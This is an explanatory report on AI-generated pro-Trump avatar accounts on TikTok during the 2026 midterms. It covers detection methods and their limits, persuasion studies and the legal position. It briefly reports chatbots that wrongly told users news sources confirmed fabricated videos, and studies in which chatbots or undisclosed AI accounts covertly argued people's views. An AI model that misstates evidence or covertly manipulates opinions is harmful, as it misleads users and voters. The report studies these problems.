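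These tests were fairly easy because the auditor used well-known generators whose makers had promised to help platforms recognise AI content. An operator can choose a program that adds no mark, or crop and copy a video until the mark is gone. TikTok's success rate for the pro-Trump avatars was therefore probably below a third, unless it used other clues.

A platform may detect signs that a video is AI-generated without labeling it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally. Viewers of the racetrack clip couldn't have told from the missing label whether the platform had missed the signs or had found them and not disclosed them.

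California began requiring the largest AI generators to mark their output on 2 August 2026, months after the Times had finished its count. The state will phase in requirements for large online platforms, sites that host AI generators, and device makers during 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

The California law also requires generators to offer the public a free detector for their own content. Later in August, Indicator and the human rights group Witness checked 13 companies, including HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars. Seven seemed to have no public detector, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the images its own company had generated. Even a perfect detector of this kind would cover only one company's content.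 If Google's detector finds nothing, the video could still have come from a competitor, so a reporter would have to try one detector after another and could never fully rule out AI.

### Software that examines the picture

A *classifier* is a program trained on many real and artificial examples. It scores how likely a picture, some frames of a video or a recording is to be AI-generated, and flags anything above a chosen cut-off. It doesn't need metadata or the operator's cooperation, but it learns to recognize the traces of the particular generators in its training examples. A newer generator may leave different traces, and the compression that platforms apply to videos can blur them.

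In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from Purdue's database of political deepfakes. Most of the videos were shorter than a minute and had low resolution, much like a typical TikTok clip. On videos, the best academic or government detector had an AUC of 74 per cent, meaning it had a 74 per cent chance of giving a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing would produce 50 per cent.

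The three detectors from a US government research programme did worst overall. One classified every fake video as real. Their developers had trained them on a narrow range of older generators, and the programme had ended, so they may not have been updated for years.

Commercial tools varied widely on still images, where the best got 93.5 per cent right and the worst 49 per cent. On videos, the three that the researchers tested got 77, 75 and 45 per cent right. One free AI model simply answered "fake" every time and scored 81.5 per cent, because most of the videos were fakes. It beat all three commercial products without detecting anything. The weakest of the three, Hive Moderation, missed about two-thirds of the fakes. (The paper's text describes this error as calling real videos fake, but the model that always answered "fake" scored zero on the same measure.)

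Further blurring or compression made little difference to most of the academic and government detectors. Lin and colleagues suggest this was because the files had already been heavily processed on social media. The larger problem was moving from clean laboratory examples to what people actually post.

The test is limited as evidence about avatars. It included only about 30 real videos and no fake voices, and many of the fakes showed famous politicians. It also dates from September 2025, so today's products may be better. Buyers still have good reason to distrust the advertising, because several companies claimed more than 98 per cent accuracy, while four of the tools tested on images scored below 65 per cent.

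Detectors also mistake real images for AI-generated ones. In May 2026, the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard published *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), which tested five leading tools on authentic images. Overall, the tools misidentified the images as AI-generated 13 per cent of the time, and one tool did so 40 per cent of the time. A platform that relied on such a tool would label many real Trump supporters' photos as AI-generated.

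### Asking a chatbot, or trusting your eyes

Someone who doubts a video may ask a chatbot about it. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, distinguished fake videos from real ones better than any other system they tested, with an AUC of 85 per cent. At the standard cut-off, it still labelled 37 per cent of the fakes as real.

NewsGuard got much worse results with 40 Sora videos that had no watermark. Grok failed to recognise 38 of them as AI-generated, ChatGPT 37 and Gemini 31. One video showed an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, and both ChatGPT and Gemini said news sources supported or confirmed the event. The results may differ partly because most of the fake videos in Purdue's set were from 2023 and 2024. The prompts may also matter, since Lin and colleagues told each model to act as a classifier and return a number, which few ordinary users would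 do.

In its own test between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center had AI tools make fake election material, such as a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box, and then asked chatbots whether it was authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. Norden told Hendrix that some chatbots linked the fakes to real events and credited them to real photographers.

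The researchers tested the chatbots again after California's law took effect, and they still failed. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots didn't check for the digital labels that the law now requires. This part of the problem should be fairly easy to fix, because reading a label doesn't require judging the picture.

A chatbot that can search the web can help detect a fake news event by checking whether anyone reported it. But it has very little to look up for the woman at the racetrack, because she claims only to support Trump and to be new to TikTok.

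Nobody has published a test of how well people recognise the pro-Trump avatars, but the way Lin and colleagues prepared their benchmark shows how hard this can be, even for professionals. Ten professional labellers judged each item from the picture and its context, without searching online. Experts then rechecked every item that fewer than eight labellers had called fake, using fact-checks, knowledge of political events and information about whoever had posted it. People scrolling through TikTok watch a clip for a few seconds and don't make these checks.

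### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose a platform had a much better classifier than any in the video tests, one that caught 95 per cent of avatar videos and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of real ones. Suppose also that 1 video in 1,000 showed an avatar, though nobody knows the true share.

Out of 100,000 videos, 100 would show avatars, and the classifier would catch 95 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the 99,900 real videos, which is 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged videos, about 9 per cent, would show an avatar. There are so many real videos that even a 1 per cent error rate would produce more false flags than there are avatars.

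The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Videos showing avatars | Real videos wrongly flagged | Correct flags per 100,000 videos | Wrong flags per 100,000 videos | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

A platform can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's cut-off, but then it misses more avatars. It can also have staff check every flag before acting, which is expensive when ten out of eleven are false alarms. The last row suggests a cheaper approach, in which the platform first finds a group of suspicious accounts where avatars are common, then runs the same classifier only on their videos.

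### Why a group of accounts reveals more than a video

The fourth method can find such a group by looking at what accounts do, such as when they post, which captions they use and whom they follow. A platform can also use its private records of devices and logins. This method can identify accounts that seem to be connected, even if no one has noticed a flaw in any of their videos.

This method can flag genuine fans, because thousands of real people may film themselves saying the same sentence as part of a trend. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, warn that accounts can seem coordinated when many people are just reacting to the same event. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one sign.

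Accounts that repeat the same slogan may belong to ordinary fans, but a shared typing error, like the one in the TikTok biographies, points to copying. The same face under several names is even harder to explain innocently, because at most one of those accounts can belong to the person shown.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all avatar accounts share a face with an account under another name, but only 1 in 10,000 real accounts does. Among 100,000 accounts, 100 of them avatar accounts, a search for shared faces would find 50 avatar accounts and about 10 real ones. It would miss more avatar accounts than the classifier did, but five out of six of its flags would be correct.

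Running the classifier on more videos from one account would help less than finding a face or caption shared across accounts. If a woman's beauty filter causes the classifier to mislabel one video as AI-generated, it will probably cause the same error in her next ten. A shared face or caption is new evidence because it doesn't depend on how artificial she looks.

But a shared face doesn't prove that AI was involved. The pro-Trump accounts on X in 2024 used photographs stolen from real women, and a search for repeated faces could have flagged the women's own accounts along with the impostors'. A platform would still need to determine which account, if any, belonged to the person in the pictures. However, it may be able to remove an account that lies about its owner without determining whether the face is AI-generated.

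The linked accounts on TikTok were easier to find because their operators reused so much material. Software can cheaply give every account its own face, voice and wording, which would leave outside investigators with little repetition to search for. The platform could still look for links in its login and device records, unless the operator had paid to disguise those too.

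## Did the accounts change anyone's mind or vote?

Nobody seems to have measured whether these accounts changed anyone's opinion or vote. By early December 2026, no survey of their viewers and no experiment with their clips had appeared. The indirect evidence points to a very small effect on votes. It covers how many people saw the videos, how many took the avatars for real people, and how similar material affects people in experiments. It is less informative about other possible effects, such as making Trump's supporters more enthusiastic or people more suspicious of strangers online.

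### How many voters could have seen the clips?

The best-known TikTok posts passed 500,000 views. Even if every view came from a different registered voter, a post with 500,000 views would have reached about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 170 million registered voters. The real share was almost certainly lower.

The view count overstates how many voters saw the clip because it includes repeat views, bots and people who can't vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bots supplied a fifth of the 500,000 views, that a quarter of the rest came from abroad, and that each remaining viewer watched twice. The clip would then have reached 150,000 people in the United States, or fewer than one for every 1,000 registered voters.

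The total number of views for all the accounts is much less certain. The 11,248 clips assumed in the cost illustration would have had about 830,000 views if they averaged 74 each, as the AI-generated soldiers that dotNex studied did. They would have had about 56 million if they averaged 5,000. The first total is too low, because the most popular posts alone had more than a million views, but nothing published rules out the second. The accounts' audiences probably overlapped, since TikTok shows people more of what they have already responded to.

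Earlier AI-assisted campaigns mostly failed to find an audience. *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), reviewed nine of them, most with apparent links to Russia or China. AI helped the operators produce more material, and faster, but the quality stayed low. Judging by public engagement figures, the campaigns reached few real users.

One of the nine, a pro-China network called Shadow Play, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers across at least 30 YouTube channels. But some of its videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Another of the nine, Spamouflage, used the same AI-generated face for an X account called "Harlan_RNC" and for the narrator of videos about American politics. The pro-Trump accounts later did something very similar.

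Engagement figures can understate an audience because they don't count people who watch without responding. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note that a French government agency thought one Russian operation had become highly visible, even though its posts got little engagement.

The pro-Trump accounts may also have done better than government propaganda. An operator who wants followers or money has a reason to drop whatever fails to attract real people, while a propagandist may have to keep repeating a client's message. The paid-actor video business that Tani investigated got well over 45 million views and 90,000 comments on YouTube, about one comment for every 500 views. That business may be a better comparison than Shadow Play if TikTok is right that spammers ran the 304 accounts.

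### Did viewers think the avatars were real?

Researchers told the Times that the comments suggested many users believed the avatars were real people, but they gave no number. Comments are a poor sample of viewers' opinions, even when bots didn't write them. Viewers who spot a fake may scroll past without commenting, and some who reply warmly may only want the avatar to follow them back, as it promised.

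The Decoder's article on the avatars cites a Japanese survey in which 51.5 per cent of respondents believed fake news to be true. It credits the survey to Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan, but doesn't give the question or the sample. The survey concerned fake videos and messages around a Japanese election, so the figure doesn't estimate how many Americans the avatars fooled.

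Some kinds of message may be just as persuasive when people know that AI was involved. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies. The arguments moved their views by almost 10 points. Labelling a message as AI-generated made no difference, although most participants believed the label.

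The avatars' effect probably depends more on viewers believing that the people shown are real. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, but the woman at the racetrack only presents herself as an example of someone who supports Trump, and she isn't real.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

To persuade someone, a political message has to reach them, and then they have to accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Most experiments test only acceptance, because researchers make sure participants see the message. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls this "enforced exposure".

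Under those conditions, AI can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or human persuader. A control group chatted about something non-political. Compared with that group, AI shifted ratings by about 14 points, elite debaters by about 8 and professional canvassers by about 7. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

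The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers had it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered.

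In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

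The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

People came across the avatars, like the hidden chatbot, while doing something else. But the chatbot could argue its case only when the subject came up, so some participants may have encountered few of its arguments, while an avatar account can post about Trump every day. The chatbot also argued against people's existing views, whereas the avatars mostly spoke to viewers who already agreed with them.

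### How a clip differs from a conversation

Conversations in the attitude experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and checkable claims seem to have made the AI persuasive. The line "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" takes a few seconds to say and contains no such claims. The woman in the clip can't answer objections, and a bored viewer can swipe to the next video.

The lack of conversation may not matter much. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI messages changed people's attitudes, but that neither interacting with the AI nor tailoring messages to each person worked much better than a single generic message. A one-way video could therefore persuade people if it argued for something, but most of the avatars' quoted lines don't.

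Viewers who already support Trump also have little room to move towards him. In an experiment before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans spent about six minutes talking to a chatbot that promoted either Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots had little effect on people who already preferred the candidate being promoted, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that this was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The average advertisement therefore moved people by about one point, and advertisements usually make some case for a candidate.

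The closest experiments on short video concern candidates who imitate influencers. In *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, Sui (2026) used AI to make videos that varied the visual style and the friendliness of the script but kept the candidate's face, voice and message the same. Neither an influencer's visual style nor a more personal script made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent.

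Sui also studied 16,572 Instagram Reels from state legislative candidates and found that those with informal visuals tended to get more engagement. In the experiments, though, that style didn't help candidates with viewers. "Likes aren't votes," one candidate said in an interview for the study. Seeming incompetent may not hurt an avatar, since it isn't running for office, but its likes are no better evidence of persuasion than a candidate's.

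Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, and posted more than 1,500 comments. Some of the accounts claimed professional expertise or personal trauma. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics in those comments, not how many minds they changed. People also go to that forum to argue, unlike most people scrolling through TikTok.

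### The illusion-of-consensus argument

The accounts might have influenced viewers without persuading them through argument. Andrew Yoon described an illusion of consensus, in which a viewer sees many strangers praising Trump and concludes that most people support him. The viewer may then gradually adopt what seems to be the majority view, or keep quiet about disagreeing with it.

For this to happen, the viewer has to see a lot of avatars. If 1 video in 1,000 showed an avatar, a person who watched 200 videos a day would see one about every five days, among many videos by real people. TikTok could show far more avatars to someone who kept watching and commenting on them, but that person would probably already be a Trump supporter.

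The viewer also has to take the avatars for separate people with independent opinions. Three avatars reading the same script represent at most one person's view. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a related deception in which real people post messages that a campaign's AI has written for them. Readers of those messages wrongly believe that the people are speaking independently, while viewers of the avatars could also wrongly believe that the people exist.

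Finally, the viewer has to revise their estimate of what other people think, which is easier on some subjects than others. Americans know from years of elections and polls that the country is divided over Trump, so seeing a few more of his fans on TikTok adds little. They may have had a weaker sense of opinion on the war with Iran. A feed full of women in fatigues could have made the war look more popular than it was, although the polls were public. Even then, the effect on voting could go either way, since people who believe their side is losing may be more determined to vote.

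The chatbot experiments can't test this argument, because participants heard from one persuader at a time. A proper test would show some people many apparent supporters and others only a few, then ask both groups what they think the public believes. Nobody seems to have done this with the pro-Trump avatars.

Some researchers expect manufactured consensus to become a more serious problem as AI agents improve. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a coordinated group of AI agents that have lasting identities and adapt as they go. The researchers warn that swarms could infiltrate online communities and fabricate agreement. But they report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they distinguish swarms from centrally managed networks of invented people.

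The pro-Trump accounts show little sign of being a swarm of AI agents that adapt to their audience. Such agents would presumably have varied their wording, but these accounts repeated one another's typing errors.

Schroeder and colleagues, who write mainly about Africa, also describe how false consensus could spread indirectly. Journalists, politicians and election monitors may use social media to gauge public opinion and mistake fake accounts for real people. Voters could then hear about the supposed majority without seeing any of the fake accounts themselves. Nobody has documented this happening with the pro-Trump avatars. Trump did repost one of them, but the post made an accusation against Gavin Newsom, not a claim about what most people think.

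Sceptics reply that the warnings go beyond the evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued two weeks after the election that AI's success in experiments should have produced visible results outside them by now, but hasn't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. These are good arguments against the claim that AI can already swing elections at will. They are weaker against the possibility of small effects, which could easily go unnoticed when nobody is measuring them.

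### Energising Trump's supporters

In a report published in The Star, AFP described the avatars as part of efforts to energise Trump's base. This aim differs from changing minds, because an unenthusiastic supporter can decide to vote without changing their opinion of Trump. One expert described the approach to the Times as "spray mode", meaning many posts instead of precise targeting.

The available experiments suggest that AI has difficulty strengthening people's existing views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI talked with participants about issues such as housing and immigration, and was instructed either to strengthen or to weaken their existing views. It made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident.

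Confident supporters don't necessarily vote, though. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on people's attitudes could be unrelated to its effects on their behaviour. A friendly greeting might also give a lonely supporter a sense of belonging that an argument about housing policy would not. But in the lines the Times quotes, the accounts ask viewers to follow or respond, not to vote.

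### Making people more suspicious

The accounts could also have damaged trust without helping Trump. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) warns that people may come to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise. The blog FiftyPlusOne similarly argues that once AI-generated campaign advertisements have eroded trust, voters may also doubt a later, more credible advertisement that makes the same claim.

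Both are predictions about AI content in general, not measurements of the avatars' effects. The avatars are most likely to hurt real Trump supporters who post videos of themselves, since strangers may now accuse them of being artificial. News coverage could spread this suspicion to people who never saw an avatar, so the number of views limits how many people the avatars could have persuaded directly, but not how many became less trusting. Some suspicion is useful, because a person who learns to doubt an unknown account's claim to be a soldier from Texas is harder to fool.

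### How many votes could have changed?

For a rough estimate of how large an audience the accounts would have needed, suppose that their clips changed the votes of 1 per cent of the people they reached. This is a generous assumption, because eight weeks of hidden argument about an economic policy had a 1-point effect, while the clips offered a few greetings. Most people also change their view of an economic policy more easily than their party.

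Much of any effect would also have worn off before November, since TikTok was already removing the accounts in April. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the last column applies that fraction. The first audience size comes from the example of a clip with 500,000 views, and the others are invented.

| People reached | Votes changed at 1 per cent | Average per House district | Average per district if a seventh of the effect lasted |
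|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 1,500 | 3 | Less than 1 |
| 1.5 million | 15,000 | 34 | 5 |
| 15 million | 150,000 | 345 | 49 |

A few hundred votes can decide a very close House race, so the largest figure could matter. But that figure depends on an audience 100 times that of the example clip and on an effect that does not fade. It also depends on every viewer being able to vote and open to switching, when many already supported Trump. The accounts are therefore unlikely to have decided more than a very close race or two, and there is no evidence that they decided any.

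### Why the Democrats' victory doesn't settle it

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and took seven Senate seats from Republicans. That result can't show that the pro-Trump accounts had no effect, because they might have won Republicans a few votes in an election the party would otherwise have lost by slightly more. They might also have put some voters off. Voters were thinking about an unpopular war and the economy, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Any effect of the accounts would be tiny compared with the effects of these other factors.

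The same problem arises with AI-generated campaign advertisements. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads. Javaid (2026) covered the aftermath for NPR under the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas, but he might have won by more without the deepfakes, or by less if they had not given him something to campaign against.

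Real pro-Trump influencers also had a bad election. Candidates backed by Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, overwhelmingly lost, according to Tech Times UK's *MAGA Influencers Face Uncertain Future After Trump's Republicans Suffer Midterm Election Rout* (2026). Danielle Lee Tomson, a researcher at the University of Washington, said of some of the best-known influencers that "a lot of their message got boring". If their audiences were tiring of the message, the avatars who repeated it may have bored viewers too. Vote totals can't confirm that guess, because the avatars' clips were available nationwide and there are no districts without them to use as a comparison.

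## Did the accounts break any law?

Posting the racetrack clip probably broke no US election law if the account's operator worked alone and nobody paid for it. The answer could be different if a campaign, a foreign government or a shop was behind the clip. No regulator or prosecutor seems to have brought a case over the 304 accounts by early December 2026.

Federal law had no general rule on AI in political advertising, as the law firm Wiley noted in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Older laws still applied, but most depended on who paid for a message, whom it depicted or what it sold.

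### When a post must name its sponsor

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on disclaimers, the notices that tell voters who paid for a political message. The FEC's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022) lists the main messages that need one: public communications that come from a political committee, expressly urge people to elect or defeat a federal candidate, or ask for contributions.

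Online, this covers only messages that someone pays to place or promote on another person's site or app. In *Technological Modernization* (2024), the FEC defined promotion as paying the platform. If a committee instead pays someone to make a video and post it to their own followers, the video needs no disclaimer.

The FEC reasoned that these followers "have sought out such communications". That fits a blogger's subscribers better than people who come across an avatar in TikTok's For You feed. But the rule depends on where the money goes, so a campaign could apparently have paid a content farm for the racetrack clip without telling viewers. The clip also doesn't ask anyone to vote, and Trump was not on the ballot.

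The campaign would still have to report the payment, but its filing might name only a contractor. Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) cites the Biden and Harris campaign, which reported paying nearly $4 million to a marketing agency that does not appear to list its influencers. California's stricter rules require campaigns to report where paid content first appeared online, unless each post discloses the payment, according to the FPPC, the state's campaign finance regulator.

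People who post without pay have much more freedom. The FEC's *Volunteer activity for nonconnected PACs* explains that an individual's unpaid online activity is not a contribution, even if it involves computers and software. It is less clear how this applies to Emily Hart's creator, who earned money from fans but, as far as anyone knows, none from a campaign.

### If the operator was foreign

The U.S. Code's *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals* bars foreign nationals from contributing to US campaigns or making expenditures to influence US elections, "directly or indirectly". The ban covers foreign governments, foreign companies, and individuals who are neither US nationals nor permanent residents. Emily Hart's creator, an Indian student, would presumably count as a foreign national. The FEC's regulation also covers any "disbursement" in connection with an election, which, read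 literally, could include paying for a subscription to an image generator.

A federal court read the ban more narrowly in *Bluman v. FEC* in 2011, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision. According to the FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017), foreigners may spend money to express their views on issues, but they may not give money to candidates or parties, or spend it to "expressly advocate for or against the election of a candidate". Campaign Legal Center objects in *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* that a foreign government can therefore spend millions in secret if it avoids phrases like "Vote for Clinton".

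On that reading, a foreigner could probably pay for the racetrack clip, or for Emily Hart's caption about abortion and deportation. There is some doubt, because the avatars mentioned Trump constantly. In its clearest approval, in 1984, the FEC let a foreigner pay for advertisements about media bias that mentioned no candidates, parties or serving federal officeholders.

A clip that said "vote Republican in Ohio's Senate race" would be much riskier legally. An American company that knowingly helped a foreign client pay for the clip could also be liable, because federal rules ban "substantial assistance" with such spending (Code of Federal Regulations, *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals*). If the client was a foreign government, the company might also have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration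 Act and label the material.

### State deepfake laws and the missing victim

The number of states with laws on political deepfakes rose during the campaign, though the counts differ. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted 26 by late 2025, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* gives 28 for January 2026, Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) gives 29 for August, and Gardner and Cleland's *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (2026) gives 31 by election day. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists five states that enacted laws between March and June 2026, so new laws account for much of the increase. The remaining differences probably come from how each group classifies laws and whether it includes ones that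 courts have struck down.

Most of these laws protect candidates from false depictions. The Texas law of 2019, for example, covers a deceptive video that appears to show "a real person performing an action that did not occur in reality". Publishing one within 30 days of an election is a crime if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence the result. The more natural reading is that the person must exist, which would exclude the blonde woman at the racetrack. A prosecutor could argue that she only has to appear real, as she was designed to, but courts usually resolve genuine ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

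Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates when the aim is to injure the candidate or influence an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The statute itself refers to "an individual" and applies only if the individual shown has not consented. An invented woman cannot consent or refuse, so the law is hard to apply to her. It would be much easier to apply if an avatar account posted a fake video of a real candidate.

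California's AB 2355 requires political committees to label advertisements that they generate or substantially alter with AI. An invented supporter could need a label under that law, but only if a committee was responsible for her. A Texas bill to require disclosure in political advertisements that use AI passed the state House but stalled in the Senate, The Texas Tribune reports.

### Bots, synthetic performers and hair removal cream

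California's bot law, passed in 2018, bans using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and so sell something or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Emily Hart's creator chose her pictures and wrote captions himself, so her account probably was not a bot. An account run from a phone farm might be. Doublespeed described its human "touch up" as the last 5 per cent of the work, and a court would have to decide whether the other 95 per cent was "substantially all". A prosecutor would also have to prove that the operator wanted to influence a vote or a purchase, which a request for followers does not show.

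New York's synthetic performer law requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose avatars that resemble no identifiable real performer, and these women fit that description well. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law covers advertisements for goods and services, so it would apply to an avatar selling hair removal cream but not to one who only praised Trump. It also took effect in June 2026, after the Times had published its count.

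Under existing federal consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires people who endorse products to disclose any "material connection" with the seller, as *Consumer Protection, Voter Deception* explains. An FTC rule from 2024 also bans testimonials from customers who don't exist. A seller could therefore be breaking the rule if an avatar claimed to have used a cosmetic cream, even if the cream worked. This means the accounts could face stricter rules when promoting products than when promoting Trump.

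Selling pictures to fans or taking their tips could be federal wire fraud, which involves using electronic communications in a scheme to get money through lies that matter to the buyer. An operator might argue that the fans received the pictures they paid for, but the Supreme Court weakened that defence in *Kousisis v. United States* in 2025, when it ruled that fraud does not require an intent to cause financial loss. It would be harder to prove that the lie mattered to the buyers. Emily Hart's creator said he told paying customers that she was artificial and that some supported her anyway. If that is true, a fraud case based on those payments would be weak. A case would be stronger against the accounts that looked like romance scams, if anyone sent them money.

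### What the Constitution protects

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how far lawmakers can extend these rules. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. An American who praises Trump under an invented name has a similar claim to anonymity, although the woman did not pretend to be many different people.

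The First Amendment also protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law used to prosecute a man who falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor. Congress then passed a narrower law against lying about certain military honours to obtain money or another tangible benefit. With an invented soldier like Jessica Foster, the government would therefore find it easier to punish lies that brought in tips than a false claim to serve in the Army.

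An operator in India or Russia may have no First Amendment rights, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad generally have none. But Americans have a right to receive information from abroad, so Congress could not simply ban all foreign political posts.

Judges have struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on First Amendment grounds, Axios reports. The California case began with a parody of Kamala Harris. In August 2025, a federal judge ruled that AB 2839, the state's restrictions on deceptive election content, violated the First Amendment. The judge also rejected a companion law, AB 2655, because its requirement that large platforms remove or label such content conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post.

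Section 230 would also make it hard to sue TikTok over the avatars' clips. It does not protect the operators, and it leaves platforms free to remove accounts under their own rules.

Disclosure rules are also vulnerable in court. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law on AI in campaign ads against a former legislator and a political action committee. The law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, and the judge found it likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, 2026, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*). A label on an invented supporter would raise a somewhat different question, but lawmakers can't assume that courts will accept a rule just because it stops short of a ban.

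### Would the bills of 2026 have covered the avatars?

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced two bills in July 2026, but neither would have covered an avatar whose operator posted on his own behalf.

The first, the U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026), would amend the existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for a campaign. That ban mainly stops candidates and their agents from posing as an opponent or another party in a damaging way. The bill would extend it to everyone, mention AI explicitly and drop the requirement that the claim be damaging. It would also cover people who claim to speak for a "fictitious political committee or organization". Under the bill, an avatar who introduced herself as the spokeswoman of an invented "Texas Nurses for Trump" might break the law, but the woman at the racetrack claims to speak only for herself.

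The second, the PAID Act, would require anyone paid by a candidate or political committee to disclose the payment in the post, according to *Schiff Introduces Bill to Improve Transparency of Paid Influencers Promoting Political Campaigns* (2026), an announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office. His office says the FEC had long tried to make this change, but the FEC deliberately left paid influencers out of its 2024 rule. One supporter quoted in the announcement warns about foreign governments paying influencers, but the disclaimer described there would not apply to those payments.

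| Who pays for the racetrack clip | Federal election disclaimer in 2026 | Disclaimer under the PAID Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; a student posts it to gain followers | No | No |
| A campaign pays a content farm to post it | No | Yes |
| A foreign government pays a content farm | No, though some foreign spending is illegal | No |
| A political committee pays a platform to boost it | Yes | Already required |

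Senator Sheldon Whitehouse proposed another bill on paid political posts (Tani, 2026, *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*). It would have the same limit, because a spammer with no client has no payment to disclose.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), from two Democrats and a Republican, might come closer. A 2023 bill with the same name would have required AI systems to put a clear notice on the pictures and videos they generate. If the new bill does the same, it would apply to AI-generated clips whether or not they were political, no matter who paid for them. Operators could still avoid the notice the same ways they avoid watermarks.

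### Should artificial speakers have to disclose themselves?

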